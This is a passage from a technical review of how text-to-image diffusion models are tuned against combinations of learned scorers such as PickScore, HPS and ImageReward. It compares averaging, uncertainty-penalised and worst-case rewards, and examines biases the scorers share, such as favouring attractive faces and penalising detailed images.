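In these experiments, adding a scorer helped when it penalised a failure that the others did not. PickScore penalises ignoring the prompt, which the aesthetic predictor doesn't. Grounding DINO penalises missing objects, and ArtifactReward penalises bent rackets. Training on the sum of HPS and Grounding DINO did not remove over-saturated colour, because HPS rewards it and Grounding DINO does not respond to it. Standardising each score separately mattered almost as much, and it improved most general measures more than the more elaborate rules added on top of it.

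Nobody has yet shown that a weighted sum stops exploitation, though in the best results there is less of it than when the same scorers are used singly. Some of that reduction might have been possible without adding scorers. Deng and colleagues used a stronger KL penalty, with no second scorer, to keep a generator from exploiting the aesthetic predictor. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared their combinations with a generator tuned on a single scorer and kept equally close to the base model, so their results don't separate the benefit of adding scorers from the benefit of changing the model less.

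## Do uncertainty penalties and worst-case rewards do better than averages?

Developers take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when scorers disagree, to stop a generator from making up for a loss on one scorer with a gain on another. In the language-model experiments, these cautious rules beat the plain mean mainly when the individual scorers were noisy. There is less evidence for image generators, and it is less direct. Four studies come close, but none tunes a generator on the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean of the same scorers. Most compare a cautious reward with a single ordinary scorer, so their gains may come from caution, the extra scorers or another change made at the same time.

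### A variance penalty on two public scorers

*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* works with two scorers that developers actually tune on, ImageReward and PickScore. Its method, TextNorm, measures how much better an image fits its own prompt than similar prompts with other meanings. For "two dogs", a simple rule or a language model writes contrasting prompts such as "three dogs" and "three cats". The scorer rates the same image against every prompt, and the new score is

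t = exp( r_0/τ ) / ( exp( r_0/τ ) + Σ_j exp( r_j/τ ) )

where r_0 is the score with the real prompt, r_j the score with contrasting prompt j, and τ a temperature that the developer sets. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The paper lists scores for two images made for "a deer and an orange", each rated against that prompt and four contrasting ones. ImageReward gives the first image 1.750 with its own prompt and at most 1.454 with the others. It gives the second image only 0.377 with its own prompt but 1.097 with "a deer", which suggests that the orange is missing. With τ = 1, the formula turns these scores into 0.36 and 0.20. An image that scored the same with all five prompts would also get 0.20, so the second image gets no credit for fitting its prompt. PickScore's values for either image differ by less than 0.03 between prompts, so at τ = 1 every image would get about 0.20. PickScore needs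 a temperature nearer 0.01, so τ has to adjust for the scale of the scores, as standardising does in other methods.

If a scorer adds the same amount c to an image's score whatever the prompt is, every term in the formula gets multiplied by exp(c/τ) and the factor cancels. A scorer that overrates glossy lighting equally for every prompt would therefore give a glossy image no advantage. This holds even if all the scorers in the ensemble share the bias, which a penalty on disagreement can't correct. But an image that is simply more beautiful gains no advantage either.

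The researchers then combine the two converted scores, a and b, either as a mean or as a mean minus λ times the variance. With only two scorers, the cautious rules are closely related:

variance = (a − b)²/4

minimum = mean − |a − b|/2

The standard deviation of two scores a and b is |a − b|/2, so the mean minus one standard deviation equals the minimum. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a variance penalty with λ = 1 lowers the mean by at most half as much as taking the minimum does. A scorer's weight turns negative only when its score exceeds the other's by more than 1/λ, so with λ = 1 the penalty never makes tuning push a score down. This can happen with standardised scores because they can differ by more than 1.

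The researchers tested the scorers on 27,500 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority rated 41.6% of the images good. The table gives each scorer's AUROC, which is the chance that the scorer rates a good image above a bad one for the same prompt, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Prompts | Number | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm with both scorers | Rule for combining |
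|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, from existing collections | 100 | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 | variance penalty |
| A number of objects | 150 | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 | variance penalty |
| Two different objects | 300 | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 | mean |

The two rules were never tested on the same prompts, so these results can't show which is better. An ablation separates the effect of the ensemble from that of the conversion. PickScore alone averaged 0.764 over all prompts. Converting it with contrasting prompts from a language model raised this to 0.780, and adding ImageReward through the ensemble raised it to 0.822, so the second scorer contributed most of the gain. Contrasting prompts chosen at random lowered the result to 0.641. The researchers did not test an ensemble of the two raw scorers, and they set τ and λ using the same human labels they evaluated on.

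They also tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts, using either supervised tuning or DDPO. In supervised tuning, the base model makes 100 images per prompt, and the generator trains on the ten that the scorer rates highest, with a KL penalty. Three annotators then compared sets of four images from the tuned models. After supervised tuning, the model tuned on TextNorm won on fit to the prompt about twice as often as it lost against each of the base model, the model tuned on ImageReward and the one tuned on PickScore. Its image quality was level or slightly better. After DDPO, its lead on fit to the prompt was larger, but its image quality fell.

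The researchers suspect that quality fell because TextNorm's settings came from the labels of annotators who had mainly judged how well images fit the prompt. A simpler reason may be that TextNorm cancels whatever a scorer adds for general attractiveness, so a strong optimiser such as DDPO can make pictures uglier without lowering its reward.

The tuning experiments don't show how much the ensemble mattered. The rival models each used one raw scorer, while TextNorm both changed the scoring formula and added a second scorer. The stopping point also differed, because each run used its own scorer to choose which saved version of the generator to keep.

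### Caution when no one can check the scorer

A more formal argument for caution comes from Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. They consider a developer who has a fixed set of rated examples and can't collect more. Their method, BRAID, tunes the generator to maximise

E_p( r(x) − u(x) ) − β · KL( p ‖ p_base )

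where r is the learned scorer and u(x) is an estimate of how wrong it might be on image x. If the error really is no larger than u(x) for any image the base model can make, then r − u never exceeds the true quality q.

BRAID estimates u in two ways. The first applies a formula to the scorer's last layer, similar to the one in the language-model method described earlier, and gives a large value for inputs unlike the training data. The second is a bootstrap, which resamples the rated examples with replacement several times, trains a scorer on each sample, and uses the lowest score as r − u. The bootstrap version is therefore a worst-case reward over scorers that differ only in which examples they were trained on.

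The case for subtracting u takes a few lines. Let J(p) be the true objective, average quality minus the KL penalty, and let Ĵ(p) be the same with r − u in place of q. Write p* for the generator that maximises Ĵ, and π for any other generator one might have wanted. Then

J(p*) ≥ Ĵ(p*) ≥ Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2 E_π( u )

The first step holds because r − u never overstates quality, the second because p* maximises Ĵ, and the last because r − u understates quality by at most 2u. The tuned generator can therefore fall short of π only to the extent that the scorer is unsure about π's images. Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives

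J(p*) ≥ J(π) − E_π( u ) − E_p*( u )

and the last term is the scorer's possible error on the tuned generator's own images, which is where tuning makes the error large.

The KL penalty is still useful alongside u. The base model captures what natural images look like and u doesn't, so with u alone the generator may start producing pictures that don't depict anything. But the base model can also make many pictures unlike the rated examples. The KL penalty is small for these, even though the scorer may be badly wrong about them.

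For the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues needed a known true score, so they used the LAION aesthetic predictor in place of human judgement. They labelled 255,490 photographs from the AVA collection with it and trained smaller scorers on those labels, using CLIP image features. Then they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts such as "cat" and "dog". Because the predictor ignores the prompt, they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether each picture contained the requested animal, and set the true score to zero if it didn't. The table tracks the baseline, which had the KL penalty (β = 1) but no uncertainty penalty. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

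| Stage of tuning | Average true score | Images without the requested animal, of 400 | Average score of the remaining images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.79 | 0 | 5.79 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 | 6.23 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 | 7.41 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 | 7.27 |

By the last checkpoint, the generator had stopped drawing the animal in 97% of its images. Both versions of BRAID, with the same KL weight, reached higher true scores than the baseline, though Uehara and colleagues show this only in a chart, without exact numbers. They picked each method's best checkpoint by its true score, so they compared BRAID with a baseline that had not yet collapsed. That makes the win more convincing, but it also means they needed the true score to know when to stop.

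The experiment didn't compare the bootstrap version, which took the minimum of four scorers, with a run on their mean. All four were trained on the predictor's labels, so a shared bias towards one look couldn't count as an error. The language-model studies that used a larger scorer as the judge have the same problem. The scorers also couldn't detect the failure in the table, leaving out the animal, because neither they nor their labels took account of the prompt. If BRAID reduced this failure, it probably did so indirectly, by keeping the generator near pictures that resemble the AVA photographs.

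A stronger KL penalty might have worked too, as it did when Deng and colleagues tuned on an aesthetic predictor. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, also tune on one scorer with a KL penalty and no estimate of uncertainty. At each denoising step, their method predicts the finished image, scores it and passes the gradient back through that single step. It reduces the score's influence on the early, noisy steps but keeps the KL penalty there at full strength, so the base model still mostly controls layout and pose. When tuned on the aesthetic predictor, ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but prompt fit and variety dropped sharply. Kang and colleagues report higher target scores than existing methods with variety preserved. An uncertainty penalty would have to beat a baseline like this to be worth adding, and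 BRAID was compared with a weaker one.

### Exploration when someone can

If the developer can ask for more ratings, the uncertainty term should be added to the reward instead of subtracted. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SEIKO. In each round, the current generator makes a batch of images, people or some other source of true scores rate them, a new scorer trains on all the ratings so far, and the generator tunes on r + u, the new scorer's reward plus its uncertainty. The bootstrap version uses the highest score among the resampled scorers as the reward, while BRAID uses the lowest.

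Adding u steers the generator towards images whose scores are uncertain. If the scorer has overrated them, the next round of ratings will correct it. The guarantee mirrors BRAID's. Averaged over the rounds, SEIKO falls short of any rival generator by at most twice the average uncertainty on the images SEIKO produced. This bound would be worrying with a fixed scorer, since tuning seeks out images with high uncertainty. Here the developer collects ratings on those images, so the bound shrinks over the rounds.

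SEIKO keeps the KL penalty against the base model and adds a second one against the previous round's generator. In the schedule for which Uehara and colleagues prove the bound, the weight on the second penalty is β times the number of rounds already completed. Working through the exact solution round by round then gives

p_i(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp( (1/β) · average over rounds 1 to i of ( r_j(x) + u_j(x) ) )

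In theory, SEIKO tunes on the average of the optimistic scorers from every round so far. An image that one early scorer overrated loses its advantage as more accurate scores from later rounds enter the average.

SEIKO tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 over four rounds, using a total of 15,360 ratings from the LAION aesthetic predictor. It reached an average score of 8.17 with the last-layer estimate of u and 7.77 with the bootstrap estimate. Using all the ratings on the base model's images and tuning once gave 7.22. Tuning in repeated rounds without u or the second KL penalty gave 6.24. Because that last run left out both, it doesn't show how much the optimism contributed.

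These scores come straight from the predictor, and Uehara and colleagues didn't check that the pictures still fit their prompts, so some of the gain may be hacking. They also didn't measure the variety of the pictures. They did measure variety in a parallel experiment on protein sequences, where the bootstrap version had the highest score and the least variety of the six methods, so optimism about unfamiliar outputs doesn't by itself produce a varied generator.

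Whether to be cautious or exploratory therefore depends on whether the reward models' mistakes get corrected. If a developer tunes on PickScore and HPS as downloaded, every overrated image stays overrated, so caution is better. A developer who pays for fresh human comparisons between rounds can explore more, but should still be cautious in the final round, because no ratings follow it and any remaining error goes into the released generator.

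### A worst case built from one scorer

Several scorers aren't strictly necessary for a worst-case reward. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking with adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A tuned generator may find spots where a scorer's output shoots up although the picture barely changes. They therefore replace the score of an image by the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it:

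r_flat(x) = min r(x + ε) over all changes ε no larger than ρ ≈ r(x) − ρ ‖∇r(x)‖

One can read this as a worst-case ensemble whose members are copies of one scorer, each applied to a slightly altered image. By the approximation on the right, it is also an uncertainty penalty that uses the steepness of the score to measure uncertainty. It can remove narrow spikes in the score but not a broad bias, because a scorer that overrates glossy pictures will also overrate slightly altered versions of them.

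The method generates an image, computes the gradient of its score, moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and tunes the generator on the score of the moved image. It also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The scorer stays fixed. Shifting the weights requires an additional gradient computation through the generator.

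Kim and Sim's evidence that steepness matters comes from tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. As training went on, they tracked the average drop in reward from a small step, which correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Many things change together during training, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

The table below gives the main results on HPSv2's test prompts. All the generators were trained on HPSv2, so PickScore and ImageReward are the held-out scorers. Each cell lists the ordinary method first and the flattened version second. AlignProp and DRTune are similar to DRaFT and ReFL but pass gradients through different sets of denoising steps.

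| Generator | Tuning method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | AlignProp | 24.93 / 32.02 | 20.21 / 21.53 | 0.032 / 0.528 |
| | DRaFT variant | 26.87 / 28.28 | 20.67 / 20.91 | 0.126 / 0.191 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 / 35.81 | 21.96 / 22.13 | 0.794 / 0.932 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 / 35.57 | 21.91 / 21.92 | 0.842 / 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | none | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
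| | ReFL | 31.21 / 32.66 | 22.66 / 23.08 | 1.039 / 1.111 |
| | DRTune | 32.36 / 33.74 | 22.78 / 22.94 | 1.095 / 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | ReFL | 31.22 / 31.43 | 22.37 / 22.41 | 1.151 / 1.168 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 / 31.86 | 22.33 / 22.41 | 1.162 / 1.212 |

(The paper disagrees with itself about ImageReward for two flattened runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its main table has 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune. The values here come from its ablation table, which agrees with the text on DRTune.)

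AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest case of hacking. Ordinary tuning raised HPSv2.1 a little but lowered PickScore below the untuned model's score, while flattening raised PickScore well above that score. On Stable Diffusion 3, flattening only returned PickScore to its level before tuning.

Flattening also raised the trained score in every row, which is odd for a cautious rule, because withholding reward from exploits should lower the score being exploited. When the trained and held-out scores rise together, the most likely explanation is that training went better. That is almost certainly what happened with AlignProp, whose HPSv2.1 score rose by seven points. Better training is useful, but it is a different benefit from less hacking.

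Another measurement supports Kim and Sim's interpretation. They computed FID, a distance between two sets of images, between each tuned generator's output and the untuned model's. With ReFL, flattening cut the distance from 76.4 to 48.7, so for that method the higher scores came with less drift from the untuned model. With DRTune, the distance rose slightly, from 88.8 to 92.9. Viewers in a 17-person study preferred the flattened versions, but Kim and Sim call the study too small for firm conclusions.

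They also flattened a weighted sum of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, using Deng and colleagues' weights. The score on ImageReward, the only scorer left out of the training reward, rose from 1.192 to 1.268 with DRTune and from 1.198 to 1.226 with ReFL. These gains are small, but this is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing an average of public scorers with a more cautious version of the same average. The flattening guards only against small changes to the image, and doesn't penalize disagreement between the three scorers.

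### What caution costs

On ordinary images, the mean is a better estimate than the minimum or a variance-penalized score. In the simple error model from earlier, tuning on the mean of four scorers with independent errors achieved 89% of what a perfect scorer would. Tuning on the minimum achieved about 82%, because the minimum of four such errors has about twice the variance of their mean. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 achieved about 86%. When the errors had a correlation of 0.7, all three rules achieved 74% or 75%, so the choice between them hardly matters for scorers that make similar errors.

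Penalizing uncertainty or taking the minimum starts to help when the scorers' errors are much larger on some images than on others. Suppose the errors of four scorers have a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar kinds of image and 1 on unfamiliar ones. The mean of the four is off by 0.5 on a typical unfamiliar image, and a generator that tries many of them will soon find some that the mean overrates by 1 point. The minimum prevents most of this, but it lowers the scores of all unfamiliar images, by 1.03 on average, against 0.21 for familiar ones. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.8 makes an unfamiliar image about 3,000 times rarer relative to an equally good familiar one. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.36, which makes it about 37 times rarer.

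Uncertainty penalties and worst-case rewards don't distinguish an unusual good picture from an unusual overrated one, so both steer the generator back towards the kinds of image on which the scorers agree. This may be an acceptable trade-off for reducing reward hacking, but it works against variety.

A noisy scorer causes a different problem. Suppose two scorers both average 0, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 0.5. Among images whose lower score falls below −1, about 95% get that score from the first scorer. Taking the minimum therefore gives the scorer with the widest spread something close to a veto, and a variance penalty lowers an image's reward whenever that scorer's score is far from the others, whether above or below. Standardising equalises the spreads but can't separate noise from judgement, so a scorer whose output is mostly noise has as much influence on the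 minimum as an accurate one. In a mean, its noise would at least partly average out.

BRAID's penalty strength, λ, was 0.001 for images and 0.1 for DNA and RNA sequences, so a value that works in one setting is a poor guide to another. Uehara and colleagues chose BRAID's λ for sequences by trying three values and checking samples against the true score. On images, they found that a wide range of values beat the baselines. TextNorm's λ came from human labels. Kim and Sim compared three neighbourhood sizes using HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward on the same test prompts as their main results. Their held-out scorers therefore had a small part in the tuning, although ImageReward varied by only 0.025 across the three sizes.

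A developer who combines public scorers has no true score to use in choosing λ and no human labels for the images the tuned generator will produce. Agreement among the scorers can't guide the choice either, because a larger λ increases it whether or not the images improve. The remaining option is to tune a separate generator for each value of λ being considered and pay people to compare the images.

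## Do the popular scorers share the same biases?

Most of the popular scorers share some biases, but averaging the scores and the more cautious rules both depend on scorers making different mistakes. Several of these biases come from the human votes the scorers learned from, and at least one comes from the older models they were built on. Even so, the scorers agree less than their shared origins suggest, and tuning on one sometimes lowers the score from another.

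### Common origins

Most older preference scorers are built on CLIP or BLIP, which both learned by matching images to captions. Papers often report several of these scorers as if they were independent checks. For example, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates its generators with PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, two of which are built on CLIP.

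The training data overlap as well. PickScore and ImageReward both learned from comparisons of images made from ordinary users' prompts, and UnifiedReward learned from existing preference sets. Ba, Zhang and colleagues say in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025) that the older sets consist mostly of images much worse than those current generators produce.

The annotators also answered similar questions. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, compared the instructions. PickScore's web app told users to "Click the image you personally prefer." The HPS annotators ranked four images, considering personal aesthetic appeal, fit to the prompt and image quality. ImageReward's instructions mentioned fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness but not personal taste, and its annotators described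 and rated each image before ranking them.

HPSv3 narrows the range of taste further. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that its annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and that its developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared choice exceeded 95%. Almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. This filtering removes careless votes, but also the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

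A newer scorer from the leaderboard site Arena draws on much broader data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The scorer's developers also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images, which should make it less sensitive to those properties. But Arena's voters choose the image they like better, so the scorer can still pick up biases in what people like.

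### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity and others by aesthetic preference. The researchers then compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should not differ much in fidelity. Both groups tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), and the effect was stronger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

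Mannering and colleagues tested the scorers with a Diffusion Autoencoder, a model that can strengthen or weaken one labelled feature of a face. They took 100 faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, including "attractive". They changed each attribute of each face by four random amounts, which gave 16,000 images, and scored them all with the caption "a photo of a face". The correlation between the size of the attractiveness edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. For the first four, no other attribute had a stronger correlation. Scores also tended to fall as faces were made chubbier, with correlations of −0.58 for HPSv2.1, −0.46 for MPS and −0.45 for HPSv3.

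Plain CLIP and the aesthetic predictor did not show this pattern, and attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for either. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all start from CLIP, so they most likely acquired the bias from the preference votes. HPSv3 has a different backbone but also shows the bias, which supports this explanation.

Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, with a template naming the edited attribute (such as "a photo of a woman's face"), and with a description of each image written by a language model. They chart the results without giving exact numbers. The language-model captions tended to weaken the correlation and removed it for ImageReward, but it persisted for every other scorer. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's instructions to annotators explain the difference. That is plausible, but ImageReward is only one scorer,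 and its backbone also differs from the others', which could be another explanation.

Editing a face can change more than the intended attribute, so they also checked real photographs. They used only HPSv3 for this, because the other preference scorers were trained only on AI-generated images. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 both with the ratings in SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces rated for beauty from 1 to 5, and with the "attractive" label on the unedited CelebA-HQ photographs. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in HPSv3's scores on real faces. On 50,000 generated faces, scored with the prompts that produced them, the correlations were positive for every combination of four scorers and five generators, ranging from 0.07 to 0.35. The bias is weaker on ordinary output than the edited faces suggest.

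Optimising a generator's output for a higher score strengthens the bias. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a score, with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On the generator PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, so the score improved as the faces moved away from the prompt. Attractiveness also rose when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore.

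One pair of images in the study shows why an ensemble may not help. The first, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, is an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. The second, from GPT-Image-2 (released in 2026), is an unattractive face without obvious flaws. With a neutral caption, all four scorers tested rate the first face higher: ImageReward (0.79 to 0.51), PickScore (20.52 to 20.03), HPSv2.1 (0.30 to 0.26) and MPS (9.23 to 7.55). Combining the scores by a weighted sum with positive weights, the minimum or a majority vote would therefore still rank the flawed face higher.

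Whether a scorer's bias toward attractive faces is an error depends on what the scorer should predict. People seem to prefer attractive faces, so a scorer that reproduces this preference predicts their votes correctly. But its scores are wrong as a measure of image quality, and for any user who asked for an ordinary face.

Mannering and colleagues can remove most of the effect by adding a correction to the score, proportional to predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. The method needs a separate model to predict attractiveness, and someone has to suspect the bias first.

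### Prompts that ask for an unattractive image

Guo and colleagues tested how scorers respond when a user deliberately asks for an image most people would call ugly. A language model added two to four undesirable qualities, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotion, to each of 300 ordinary image captions. These qualities came from the "bad" end of an existing rating guide. Ten generators then made one image from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. A large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed closely with people's, judged which image fitted the altered prompt better. Each scorer rated both images against the altered prompt and was correct if it gave the better-fitting one the higher score.

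The table shows these results and those of a second test, in which an image editor made a happy face angry, frightened or sad and the prompt asked for the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Altered prompt | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, not tuned on preferences | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP, not tuned on preferences | 91.3% | | | |
| PickScore | 85.1% | | | |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% | | | |
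| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| MPS | 70.6% | | | |
| HPSv2.1 (HPSv2 for emotions) | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

BLIP and CLIP did best, so understanding the prompts was not the obstacle. The preference scorers built on them did worse, which again suggests that the votes introduced the bias. However, the test favours scorers that ignore beauty. CLIP's accuracy and F1 score together imply that the unattractive image was correct in roughly 90% of cases or more, so always choosing it would have given a nearly perfect result.

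The bias varies widely among the scorers. PickScore did nearly as well as CLIP on this test, although it was among the scorers most sensitive to attractive faces. ImageReward was the least sensitive to faces of the preference scorers but came only fifth of the eight scorers on this test. HPSv2.1 did poorly on both tests. HPSv3, the newest, was wrong more than half the time. PickScore and HPSv3 would therefore disagree about unattractive images in an ensemble, and a cautious rule would withhold reward from many of the images the user had asked for.

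Guo and colleagues also gave HPSv3 2,928 photographs whose blur, grain or odd exposure appeared to be intentional. A generator made a clean version of each scene from a caption that left the style out. Even when the prompt asked for the style, HPSv3 scored the clean images an average of 5.90 points higher, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of generators. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the paintings were not hard to recognise.

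One generator in the study, DanceFlux, was tuned on two scorers, HPSv2.1 for aesthetics and CLIPScore for fit to the prompt. In about 64% of cases, its image for the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than its image for the original caption did. When Guo and colleagues asked for angry faces, DanceFlux's BLIP score was 0.27, against 0.51 for Flux Dev, which had not had that tuning. For happy faces DanceFlux scored higher, 0.61 to 0.50. Although CLIP did well on the test and HPSv2.1 did badly, including CLIPScore in the reward was not enough to offset HPSv2.1's bias, perhaps because CLIPScore varies so little between images that HPSv2.1 dominated.

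Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium behaved differently after tuning on PickScore alone. Its images for the altered prompts became more conventionally pretty, but the judge chose them as the better fit about as often as before (p = 0.57 for a decline). That agrees with PickScore's good result in the table.

### Images richer than their prompt

Ba and colleagues describe a bias that starts in the backbone. CLIP compares a picture with a text by the angle between their representations. Ba and colleagues approximate the score as

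CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) the information in the image and I(v;t) the part they share. Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and a plain image contains those 4 and 5 others. Its score is 4/√(4 · 9), or 0.67. A more detailed image with the same 4 units and 12 others gets 4/√(4 · 16), or 0.50, although it leaves out nothing the user asked for. The formula is a rough analogy, because CLIP doesn't compute information, but it explains why short prompts and detailed pictures might be a bad combination.

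To measure the effect, they took 360,000 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic data, had a language model expand each one, and generated a new image from the expanded version. Each prompt then had three images: the one users had rejected, the one they had preferred, and the new, richer one. The first result column shows how often each scorer agreed with the users, and the second shows how often it scored the richer image above the one users had preferred.

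| Scorer | Agrees with users | Puts the richer image first |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, contrastive score | 63.3% | 48.4% |
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| BLIP, matching score | 63.9% | 58.3% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP have an inherent flaw. The table supports this for the untuned models and ImageReward, which ranked the richer image first at about the rate of chance or a little more often. PickScore and HPSv2 did so about three times in four, so their training on preference votes seems to have offset much of the backbone's bias, the opposite of what happened with faces. However, Ba and colleagues assumed the richer images were the best without having users vote on them, and some expanded prompts may have added things a user wouldn't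 have wanted.

In a second test, they ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on both the original and expanded prompts. The expanded prompts lowered BLIP's matching score from 0.831 to 0.757, CLIPScore from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. HPSv2 and PickScore barely changed, and the aesthetic score rose from 6.555 to 6.780. A developer who adds CLIPScore to an ensemble to check prompt fit may therefore also be penalizing detail.

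Ba and colleagues then tuned the same generator on their own scorer, which uses only the image. Ten annotators preferred the resulting images to the untuned generator's in 70.9% of comparisons, and to those from a version tuned on PickScore in 61.7%. This suggests that people do like the extra detail.

### How strongly the scorers agree

The effective-number formula requires the correlation between the scorers' errors, which published tables mostly don't report. One experiment does allow an estimate of how closely the scores themselves agree. Xu and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, picked the best according to one scorer and recorded its ImageReward score.

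ImageReward's scores have an estimated correlation of 0.49 with PickScore's and 0.42 with those of the first version of HPS on prompts from real users. A second set of prompts gives 0.47 and 0.40. These estimates assume that two scorers' scores for a prompt's images are jointly normal. The correlation then equals the gain in ImageReward score from choosing the best of 64 images by the other scorer, divided by the gain from choosing by ImageReward itself. On the real-user prompts, the average ImageReward score was 0.106 for the plain generator, 1.337 for images chosen by ImageReward, 0.703 for those chosen by PickScore and 0.627 for those chosen by HPS.

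Those figures are lower than the agreement within Eisenstein and colleagues' language-model ensembles. The same calculation on their summaries gives 0.89 for scorers that shared a pretraining run and 0.76 for scorers that didn't. Public image scorers are trained on different votes and sometimes use different backbones, and they look more independent than copies of one model with different random seeds.

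A correlation of about 0.45 between scores still includes agreement about real quality. If f is the share of each score's variance that reflects real quality, the correlation between the errors is

ρ = ( R − f ) / ( 1 − f )

If quality explains none of the scorers' agreement, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.45, and the three scorers count as 1.6 independent ones. If quality accounts for a quarter of the variance, ρ is 0.27 and they count as 2.0. If it explains all of the agreement, their errors are independent and they count as three. These values assume that PickScore and HPS agree no more with each other than with ImageReward, but they may well agree more because they share a backbone. The estimate also covers only images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without tuning.

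Xu and colleagues also tuned the generator on each scorer with ReFL. Tuning on ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.106 to 0.607. Tuning on HPS raised it to 0.475 and tuning on PickScore to 0.462, each more than 70% of the gain from tuning on ImageReward itself. On the second set of prompts, tuning on PickScore raised ImageReward slightly more than tuning on ImageReward did. Tuning on one scorer seems to change a generator mainly in ways that raise the other scores too. Much of this shared gain may be real improvement rather than shared bias, though, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a weak generator.

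Accuracy tables can't show whether scorers share biases. In Guo and colleagues' test, PickScore was wrong on 14.9% of pairs and ImageReward on 23.8%. They might never be wrong on the same pair, or ImageReward might be wrong on every pair that PickScore gets wrong. The correlation between their errors could therefore be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.75. At the low end, the two scorers would be equivalent to 2.6 independent scorers, because opposite errors cancel, and at the high end to only 1.1.

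Correlations with human ratings also leave it largely open whether the scorers share biases. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that, on prompts about colour, ImageReward's rank correlation with human scores was 0.58 and PickScore's was 0.26. Given those values, the correlation between ImageReward and PickScore could be anywhere from −0.63 to 0.94. A direct answer would need every scorer's output and human ratings for the same images, both before and after tuning.

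### Where the scorers pull apart

Tuning experiments give the best evidence that the scorers are partly independent, because they show one score rising while another falls. Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on three public scorers in turn. The table shows how each measure changed from the untuned generator.

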